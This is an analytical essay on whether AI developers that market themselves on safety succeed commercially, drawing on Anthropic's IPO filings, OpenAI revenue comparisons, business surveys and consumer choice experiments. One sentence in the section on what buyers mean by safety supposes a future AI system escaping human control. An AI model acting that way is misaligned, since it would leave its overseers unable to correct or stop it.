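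Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. No other developer has made safety so central to its pitch. The company told investors and recruits that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while its safety "always remains ahead", and that its business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. Gross left for Meta in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable model or research paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

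### Rivals that did not sell safety

xAI is the hardest of the three rivals to classify. When Musk launched it in 2023, he argued that an AI built to be curious and truthful would be the safest kind, and the company named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. On those facts, xAI could move to the main list. But within months it was advertising its chatbot, Grok, as willing to answer questions that other systems refused, which made a selling point of its rivals' caution.

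Meta's position has also shifted. It let anyone download its Llama models while Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, ridiculed fears of human extinction, but it later published its own safety framework. DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, won users with low prices and downloadable models.

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and credited the lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. A safety-branded developer was therefore ahead of at least one rival that had mocked caution, though Anthropic's choice of market could explain the lead.

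These three companies cannot show how a typical careless start-up performs, because Meta had an enormous advertising business, High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and Musk was already one of the richest people in the world. People also know about all three because they became prominent, so comparing safety-branded failures with them would make carelessness look more profitable than it is.

Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research labs founded over two years, with $23 billion in funding between them. Fewer than 35 per cent, or ten at most, had released anything commercial. Safe Superintelligence is unusual among these labs for the amount it has raised, but like most of them it has nothing to sell.

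### How much a success proves

An invented example shows how much survivorship bias can matter. Suppose each safety-branded developer has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the front of the industry if competition punishes care severely ("strong selection"), and a 20 per cent chance if it punishes care only a little ("weak selection"). Three developers try, and exactly one succeeds.

Under strong selection, the probability of that result is 3 × 0.05 × 0.95², or 13.5 per cent. Under weak selection, it is 3 × 0.20 × 0.80², or 38.4 per cent, which is 2.8 times as high. If strong and weak selection were considered equally probable beforehand, the result raises the probability of weak selection from 50 to 74 per cent.

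Each success multiplies the ratio by 4 (20 per cent divided by 5 per cent), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.84 (80 per cent divided by 95 per cent). Eight failures therefore cancel one success almost exactly. Someone who remembered Anthropic but had never heard of eight similar companies that folded would wrongly think the evidence supported weak selection.

With the six developers in the table, the result depends on which of them count as successes:

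| Developers counted as reaching the front | Probability under strong selection | Probability under weak selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | 23.2% | 39.3% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 3.1% | 24.6% | 8.0 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind | 0.2% | 8.2% | 38 |

The second row follows the table's own labels, so it counts OpenAI as a careful developer that succeeded. Its ratio of 8 may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. If OpenAI got to the front by giving up the care it had promised, its success is an example of selection among practices, and the first row is the right one. DeepMind raises a different problem, because its researchers got to the front as part of Google, which could pay for both their computing and their caution out of its advertising income.

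Safe Superintelligence counts as a failure in all three rows, which is premature for a company barely two years into a long project. Leaving it out would raise each ratio by about 19 per cent. Adding failures missing from the list would lower the ratios. Adept, for example, started in 2022 and described its approach as a safe path to general intelligence, and Amazon hired its founders two years later. Including it would reduce the 8.0 ratio to 6.8. The list may also omit smaller companies that closed before anyone wrote about them.

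The calculation also assumes the six results are independent, but the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came from OpenAI, and a founder of DeepMind started Inflection. If OpenAI's early staff were exceptionally good at building large models, that could explain both its success and Anthropic's, regardless of how much the market valued safety. The larger ratios in the table are therefore too high.

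A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic may have been chosen for study because it succeeded. If an analyst picks Anthropic because it leads the industry, the observation that it leads was certain under both strong and weak selection. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the observation is not evidence for either. Searching a larger field for a success does not help, because among 100 safety-branded entrants the chance of finding at least one at the front would be 99.4 per cent even under strong selection.

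Few people would be debating the commercial value of safety if Anthropic had failed, so a cautious analyst should exclude it and count the other five developers. If OpenAI counts as a success, there is one success in five, which has a probability of 20.4 per cent under strong selection and 41.0 per cent under weak, a ratio of 2.0. If OpenAI does not count, there are no successes, which is 2.4 times as likely under strong selection as under weak. Whether the evidence favours weak or strong selection therefore depends on whether OpenAI kept its promises.

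The figures of 5 and 20 per cent also need a baseline. If start-ups that spend nothing on safety reach the frontier only 5 per cent of the time, then a 5 per cent success rate among those that do spend on it would not show that safety spending hurt their chances. Nobody has a complete list of the start-ups that spend nothing on safety, and the 29 new labs are too young for their success rate to be measured.

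### Whether safety spending caused the failures

The calculation also leaves out the causes of outcomes, so a developer that ran out of money for reasons unrelated to safety still counts as a failure.

DeepMind agreed to be bought because it wanted to move faster. Without outside backing, its route to superintelligence would have been slower and riskier, according to *Book Review*, an account of the company's history. Its demand for a safety board evidently did not deter buyers, and *DeepMind and Google* reports that early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent. OpenAI also needed more money. When it created an arm that could take investors' money in 2019, it said it would need billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers, and did not mention safety costs.

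Inflection had plenty of money, but its chatbot earned back little of it in a market where ChatGPT was already widely known. Five months after Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, which had sold entertainment and companionship and never made safety its main selling point. If large companies were absorbing chatbot start-ups whether or not they emphasized safety, caution is a poor explanation for Inflection's fate.

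Even when a developer is short of capital, its focus on safety may be to blame, because investors may hold back from a company that promises to be careful. The best evidence against this is Safe Superintelligence, which promised to put safety before sales. Peers noted in *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means* that the company raised its first $1 billion when it was three months old and had ten staff and no product. Still, Sutskever was among the most famous researchers in the field, and he might have raised as much for a company with no interest in safety.

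Safe Superintelligence is also the only developer on the list that gave up revenue as a matter of policy. It refuses to sell products so that customers cannot rush its research. This care is costly, and investors have covered the cost so far. Because the company has no sales to lose, its survival shows that investors will wait for a careful developer, but not how customers would respond to one.

Conjecture is the developer most likely to have failed because of its care about safety. Its Cognitive Emulation approach was meant to limit what a system could do, which gives buyers who want the most capable model a reason to go elsewhere. But Conjecture had a tiny fraction of the money that frontier models require, so a company of its size would probably not have reached the frontier even if it had ignored safety.

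## Revenue and market share, 2023 to 2026

Of the six safety-branded developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have large sales of their own to outside customers, and only Anthropic has published its accounts. Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results.

### Anthropic's accounts

The figures up to June 2026 are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, and the third-quarter figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Auditors must check the annual figures in a Form S-1, but companies may include unaudited figures for part of a year.

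| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | −$8.06 billion | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | −$693 million | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$567 million | $23.3 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, and computing is the largest of those costs. Anthropic spent more than $14 for every dollar of revenue in 2023, $2.76 in 2025 and $1.04 in the first half of 2026. Its 2025 costs included $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

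Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. This was the company's first operating profit, and it made a loss in the next quarter. Anthropic attributed that loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that the company's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to roughly $1.70 in the third quarter, when computing cost about $10 billion.

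Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which leaves out share-based pay and some other costs. On that measure, it made $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with an unadjusted loss of $693 million. Shares are a form of pay, though, so the unadjusted result is a better guide to whether sales cover the full cost of the business. The company was in no immediate danger of running out of money, because its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in those six months and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets.

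The net loss of $80.7 billion is mostly an accounting charge. Amazon, Google and others had put billions of dollars into Anthropic through convertible notes, which are debt that later turns into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch explain that the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and that the company had to record the increase as a loss because the notes were still debt. If an investor lends $100 through a note that will convert into shares worth $100, and those shares rise to $500, the company records a $400 loss even though it has paid no money.

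Changes in the value of notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion, or about 90 per cent, of Anthropic's net loss for the half-year. The operating loss accounted for less than 1 per cent. This kind of charge grows when investors value the company more highly, so the net loss is not evidence that the market was punishing Anthropic.

### Why run rates exceed booked revenue

Until Anthropic filed for an IPO, outsiders mostly followed it through its run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists run rates of $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. The run rate at the end of 2024 was 2.6 times that year's booked revenue, the sales actually recorded over the year. At the end of 2025, it was about twice the year's booked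 revenue.

Neither number need be wrong. A run rate measures the pace of sales at the end of the year, while booked revenue includes all the slower months before that. If sales grow at a constant percentage rate, and the run rate rises from *A* to *B* over the year, then booked revenue is:

(*B* − *A*) / ln(*B*/*A*)

For 2024, this gives $913 million divided by 2.44, or $374 million, close to the actual $386 million. For 2025, it gives about $3.6 billion, which is $0.9 billion too low because Anthropic grew fastest early in the year. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* reports that the company's run rate had already doubled to $2 billion by the end of March.

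Anthropic's stated run rates fit its later accounts fairly well. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* multiplied second-quarter revenue by four and got $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate the company had announced in May. But Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that run rates fall outside standard accounting rules and that some companies calculate them from signed orders instead of revenue.

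People have also mistaken OpenAI's run rate for its revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave figures of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, and Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* presented them as annual revenue. OpenAI's audited revenue was $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025. Friar's figures were almost certainly year-end run rates, since OpenAI had said during 2025 that it was on course for $20 billion by December, as Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* reported.

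### Anthropic beside OpenAI

OpenAI has not released its accounts. The audited figures come from documents obtained by the technology writer Ed Zitron, who wrote in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that the Financial Times had independently verified them. For 2026, there are only press reports, most of them about what OpenAI told its investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects those for the second and third quarters.

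| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two | Source of OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.7 billion | 9% | Leaked audited accounts |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion | 26% | Leaked audited accounts |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% | Press report |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% | Press report |
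| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | 63% | Unnamed sources |

On these figures, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 and then kept its lead but did not widen it. But the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

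The effect of the two companies' different methods of counting revenue is hard to estimate. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, when by its own method it was $50 billion. Mills's sources said the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. If so, a fair comparison requires multiplying OpenAI's revenue by 1.4. OpenAI would then have sold about $9.4 billion in the second quarter and $14 billion in the third. Anthropic would still have overtaken it in the second quarter, but its share of the two companies' third-quarter revenue would be 55 per cent instead of 63.

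Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* offers a different explanation, that investors took an August estimate of $40 billion and added reported growth of 70 per cent. If so, the $70 billion was a mistake and provides no basis for an adjustment. An adjustment would have to multiply OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by about 1.7 to match Anthropic's, so Anthropic's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

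The companies differ more in spending. Dina reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of 15 cents per dollar. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

The revenue totals reported for Google, Meta and xAI can't be compared with Anthropic's because they include other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made $132 billion in profit on $403 billion of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), but those totals combine its Gemini models with search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. The totals for Meta and for SpaceX, which owns xAI, are just as mixed. The closest substitute is data on which models business customers say they use and which ones they pay for.

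### What surveys of businesses measure

Businesses supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025, according to Liberal.gr. The best-known estimates of developers' shares of the business market come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies building AI applications in the summer of 2025. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first with 32 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 25, Google with 20, Meta's Llama models with 9 and DeepSeek with 1. All other developers, including xAI, shared the remaining 13 per cent.

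TechBriefly (2025) notes that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic. Menlo's survey sample was also small. If Menlo had picked its respondents at random and each had used a single developer, the margin of error on Anthropic's 7-point lead would have been about 12 points. Respondents instead reported how they divided their use among developers, which should make the estimate more precise, but sampling error alone could still have put the developers in the wrong order.

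In December 2025, Menlo reported shares of 40 per cent for Anthropic and 27 per cent for OpenAI. According to Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance*, these were shares of spending, weighted by customer size, whereas the summer figures were shares of usage. Both reports put OpenAI at 50 per cent in 2023, but shares of usage and spending would rarely match because developers charge very different prices. The trend across the two reports is therefore only approximate.

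Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on Menlo's estimates. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's estimate that Anthropic had 24 per cent of the business market in 2024, and The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* gives Menlo's estimate of the whole market late that year as $3.5 billion. Together they imply $840 million for Anthropic. That is more than twice its booked revenue for 2024, but slightly below its year-end run rate of $1 billion, which included sales to consumers. If Menlo's $3.5 billion was the annual pace of spending at the end of the year, the estimate was reasonable.

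Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm and an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, according to The Decoder. OpenAI received about 56 per cent of these companies' spending on models. Some 78 per cent of the companies used OpenAI's models in live products, and 44 per cent used Anthropic's.

Each investor found that the company it had backed was in the lead, but differences between their samples could explain this without any bias. Menlo included start-ups and chose people who were building AI applications, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only executives of large companies. Andreessen Horowitz compared its results with data from Yipit, which tracks about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies. Yipit found around 85 per cent using OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent using Anthropic. This supports Andreessen Horowitz's ranking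 of the two by number of customers, but not its estimate of spending.

### What card payments measure

Ramp manages business expenses, so it can see what its customers pay for without asking them. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* explains that the company's index covers payments by company card and by invoice. In October 2025, 14.3 per cent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 35.8 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that by April 2026, 34.4 per cent paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI.

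The index gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that pays millions. The Decoder adds that Ramp's customers are mostly American. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud business may appear in the data as a customer of Amazon rather than Anthropic. Similarly, only 4.5 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid for Google's AI in January 2026, possibly because many others received it as part of a larger Google contract.

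Anthropic gained most of these customers without taking them from OpenAI. In January 2026, 19.5 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, and Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. About four in five of Anthropic's customers on Ramp therefore also paid OpenAI. Between October and April, Anthropic gained 20 percentage points while OpenAI lost fewer than four.

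Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models had not taken a visible number of customers from either company by mid-2026. But it also found that many businesses cared about the cost of AI and were drawn to cheaper models for particular tasks.

All these sources show Anthropic's share rising, and its accounts show the same trend, so Menlo's financial interest in the company cannot have created it. Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI by mid-2025 according to Menlo, in April 2026 according to Ramp, and in the second quarter of 2026 as measured by the two companies' revenues. A claim that Anthropic "leads the market" therefore needs to specify a date and a measure.

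Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. The amended filing gave a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The company's total revenue over twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same period, existing customers accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900.

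### Coding and consumer use

Anthropic's position is strongest in programming. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Claude's share of businesses' coding work with AI at 42 to 54 per cent, and OpenAI's at about 21 per cent. It attributes these figures to independent surveys but does not name them, so it is unclear whether the surveys were independent of Anthropic's investors.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached an annual revenue run rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18 per cent of the company's $14 billion total. That share understates how much Anthropic depended on programmers, because other companies also paid to use its models in their coding tools.

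OpenAI is far ahead among consumers. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In May 2025, Claude's chatbot had only 2 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic, according to figures from the web-analytics firm Similarweb that Mediafax reported. Claude may well have gained ground since, but ranking the companies by users would still give a very different result from ranking them by revenue.

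### The slower third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 132 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 144 per cent in the second and 47 per cent in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. In dollars, revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

According to the accounts, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1,127 per cent higher than a year earlier, so Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 must have been about $1.38 billion. Subtracting that and the first half's $1.16 billion from the total for 2025 leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter, 48 per cent more than in the third. Anthropic was therefore growing about as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as it had at the end of 2025. Growth was unusually fast in the two quarters in between, when revenue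 more than doubled each time.

Of the explanations that Mowshowitz listed, a seasonal lull fits OpenAI's results worst. A lull should have slowed both Anthropic and OpenAI, unless their customers have very different habits, but OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18 per cent in the second quarter to almost 50 per cent in the third. The figures fit better with an explanation specific to Anthropic, such as the data-retention rule, or with one based on its competition with OpenAI.

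Price may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Ramp had warned in May that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same work as Anthropic's for less and that customers could switch at almost no cost.

Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. In May, VentureBeat listed this among the threats to the company's lead, and Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter suggest that it needed capacity urgently. A developer that runs out of capacity has to turn away sales, even if customers like its products.

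Another possible cause is distillation, in which other developers use a model's answers to train their own models. These developers pay for the answers, so Anthropic loses revenue when it stops them. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic had been trying to limit distillation, but that the amended filing gave no further detail about how this affected sales. Even a large loss would be hard to attribute to safety, because any developer has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its models.

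Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The amended filing did not include October revenue, so it does not show whether it did.

### Survival and growth

Between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue went from about a tenth of OpenAI's to 1.7 times as much. Anthropic therefore gained about 280 log points on OpenAI in a little over two years, or about 130 a year. A constant difference in accounting methods would not change this estimate, because it would affect the ratio equally at the start and the end. However much Anthropic's care slowed its growth relative to OpenAI's, other differences between the companies outweighed that effect by about 130 log points a year.

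OpenAI also promised safety when it began, so comparing Anthropic with OpenAI cannot show how Anthropic fared against developers that never made such a promise. Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates for that comparison, but their AI sales are mixed with other business. Menlo's survey gave Meta's models a much smaller share of usage than Anthropic's in mid-2025. However, businesses can download Llama and run it themselves, so that share is a poor guide to Meta's revenue.

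Anthropic also has not yet had a year without rapid growth. In the twelve months after September 2026, it must pay about $69.8 billion under its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so if its sales stopped growing, these payments would exceed its revenue even before staff costs. The company held $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets, enough to get through one such year but not many.

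## Whether customers choose a developer for its safety

Anthropic's sales show that customers wanted its products, but not why. In its Form S-1, the company wrote that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises. If it had proof that customers paid extra for its caution, it would have good reason to show investors, though fear of lawsuits may explain the tentative wording. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing. If he is right, its managers probably did not expect new shareholders to welcome the expense.

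### What buyers mean by safety

Buyers use "safety" to mean several things. They may want to protect themselves by using a model that follows instructions, makes few mistakes and does not leak their data. They may want to protect other people, such as those who could be harmed if someone used the same model for fraud or a cyberattack. Or they may want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, for example from a future system that escapes human control.

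A developer can charge a bank for a more reliable model because the bank gets the benefit itself, but a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who buy from a careless rival or buy nothing. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $100 million and reduces the risk by an amount worth $1 billion to the world, or 12.5 cents to each of 8 billion people. If the developer has 20 million customers and each pays the full value of their own gain, it collects $2.5 million, which is 2.5 per cent of the measure's cost. Even this is optimistic, because a customer who left would still get the same benefit as long as enough others stayed.

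Some customers may pay for other people's safety out of conscience. Businesses also have a selfish reason to care, since a company whose chatbot helps a fraudster may face lawsuits and bad publicity. But protecting third parties can make a product worse for the customer. To catch misuse, a developer may have to store customers' conversations and sometimes read them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule was one such measure, and business customers objected to it because they wanted their own data kept safe.

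### What business buyers say

The survey result most favourable to safety is from 2024. Willison quotes Menlo's finding that organisations moving to a new model most often cited security and safety (46 per cent), then price (44), performance (42) and expanded capabilities (41). But in Menlo's summer 2025 survey, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*, 61 per cent gave performance as a reason for switching, 36 per cent price, and only 22 per cent security and compliance.

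The category changed from "security and safety" in 2024 to "security and compliance" in 2025, though buyers may also have changed their minds. Someone worried about data leaks could have chosen either category, because neither separates data protection from preventing a catastrophe. The 2024 answers were so close together that their order means little. The 2025 percentages may be based on very few people, because Menlo Ventures found that only 11 per cent of its 150 respondents had switched supplier in the past year. If only those 17 or so people answered the question, about four of them mentioned security.

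*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), draws on a survey of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviews with more than two dozen buyers. It found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive explained that all the models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered much more. When products become more alike, buyers pay more attention to the remaining differences, which could eventually help a careful developer, although this executive focused on price.

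By June 2026, Anthropic's customers had become unhappy about costs. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand and the client is anonymous. However, Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, said on the record that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing.

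Large companies say they value trust, but they can mean several things by it. In a16z's survey of 100 executives in January 2026, 65 per cent preferred to buy AI products from established suppliers where they could, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing. This kind of trust mostly helps Microsoft. The survey also found that trust in both OpenAI and Anthropic had risen since 2024, so the rise gives neither an advantage over the other.

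These surveys could understate the importance of safety if buyers treat it as an entry requirement. A company's security department may reject risky suppliers before anyone compares the rest, and the people who make the final choice will then say they chose on performance. If a buyer requires a safety score of at least 7 out of 10, a developer that improves from 6 to 7 can win the contract, but one that improves from 7 to 9 gains nothing. More care would help a developer win business only up to the level that every serious supplier already meets, and *b* would be zero beyond that. To test this, researchers would need to ask buyers which suppliers they rejected and why.

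### Whether coding explains Anthropic's sales

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic built better tools for programmers. Menlo dates the company's rise to its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. According to the 2024 passage that Willison quotes, some businesses switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Menlo put Claude's share of the coding market at 42 per cent by mid-2025, twice OpenAI's 21 per cent.

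Those figures can be used to estimate how much of Anthropic's lead came from coding. In Menlo's estimates, Anthropic led OpenAI by 7 points across all business usage and by 21 points in coding (42% to 21%). If coding made up a third of usage, it would account for the entire 7-point lead. If it made up more than a third, OpenAI would have been ahead in other uses combined. This assumes that Menlo measured coding shares in the same way as overall shares, and with 150 respondents the result is rough.

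Anthropic's customers also fit the coding explanation. Wang and colleagues found its highest adoption among software companies and start-ups, and reported that technically advanced buyers typically chose it for engineering and coding. If businesses had chosen it for safety, its share should have been highest among cautious buyers. Google did better in large enterprises, partly because they already used its cloud service and trusted its brand.

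Executives in the January 2026 survey also attributed their use of Anthropic's models in software development and data analysis to rapid gains in capability since late 2024. a16z invests in OpenAI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the quality of Anthropic's models, but it may also have little interest in crediting the company's safety.

Customers also move quickly to Anthropic's newest models. Menlo found that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 per cent of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83 to 16 per cent. Anthropic's reputation for caution is unlikely to have changed much in that month, so the new model's abilities are a much better explanation for the switch. Still, these customers had already decided to buy from Anthropic and were choosing between two of its models.

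Consumers show the same pattern. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent, but it had 33 per cent of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39 per cent. People used Claude significantly less for companionship, where they may reveal a lot about themselves. If they had chosen Claude mainly because they trusted it with private information, its share of companionship use should have been higher.

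The coding explanation does not rule out a role for safety. A coding agent can read a company's source code and change its systems, so buyers may care more about trust in this market than in others. Programmers can also see quickly whether a model follows instructions, and Anthropic's safety research may have helped its models do so. But a developer with equally good coding tools and no reputation for caution would probably have won many of the same customers.

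### What people would pay for

Choice experiments avoid some of the problems of asking people for their reasons. Researchers show each person pairs of products with different features and prices, and infer from the choices how much people value each feature. Zou gave each respondent six choices between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the developer trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

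Zou assumed that a plan's appeal is a weighted sum of its features plus a random term. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight for price gives the feature's value in dollars. Roughly speaking, a guarantee of no human review raised the chance that someone chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point, so the guarantee was worth about $11 a month.

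| Guarantee | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

All three guarantees protect the user. The most valuable one, a promise never to look at conversations, may even put other people at risk, because the developer will find it harder to investigate someone who is planning an attack. If a developer reviews suspicious conversations, its service could be worth up to $11.20 a month less to each customer. That loss would be reduced by whatever customers would pay to protect strangers, which the experiment did not measure.

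The dollar amounts probably overstate real spending, since nobody had to pay. More than 80 per cent of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they wrote, and a developer gets little commercial benefit from a precaution its customers don't know about.

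*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalised AI service bid more than the label was worth to them. This suggests that data security can pay for itself. However, the label removed all risk of a leak, which no real developer can promise, and it protected only the person who bought it.

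The same method could measure demand for the other kinds of safety. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports an experiment in which 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany chose between AI systems with different traits for an imagined medical, financial or educational setting. Researchers could instead offer two equally good assistants, one of which costs $2 more a month because its developer tests every model for its usefulness in making biological weapons. The best version would use real subscriptions and include the staff who buy software for large companies, because they control most of the money.

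Claude's reputation could have commercial value. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both assistants for trustworthiness, 59 per cent placed Claude above ChatGPT, and 66 per cent placed it above Gemini. But this trust was concentrated among Claude's users, 76 per cent of whom put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Among their own non-users, ChatGPT scored 54 per cent and Gemini 60 per cent. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. In either case, its reputation for safety had not reached much of the public.

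### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in early 2026 gave consumers an unusually clear chance to reward a developer for protecting other people. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, the administration moved to restrict its government business after Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Probably few of the people who downloaded Claude because of the dispute expected to be safer themselves.

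At the end of February, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. Anthropic said that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Given the timing, the dispute very likely contributed to the jump in downloads. The jump is the best evidence that some consumers will reward a developer for restrictions that do not benefit them.

But other events during the two months covered by the subscriber figure may also have attracted subscribers. Anthropic released new models and ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, just as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Zou's respondents valued an assistant without sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, so some new subscribers may have come to avoid advertisements. OpenAI also announced its own agreement with the Department of Defense within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.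 People who left ChatGPT in protest may have chosen Anthropic because it was prominent in the news.

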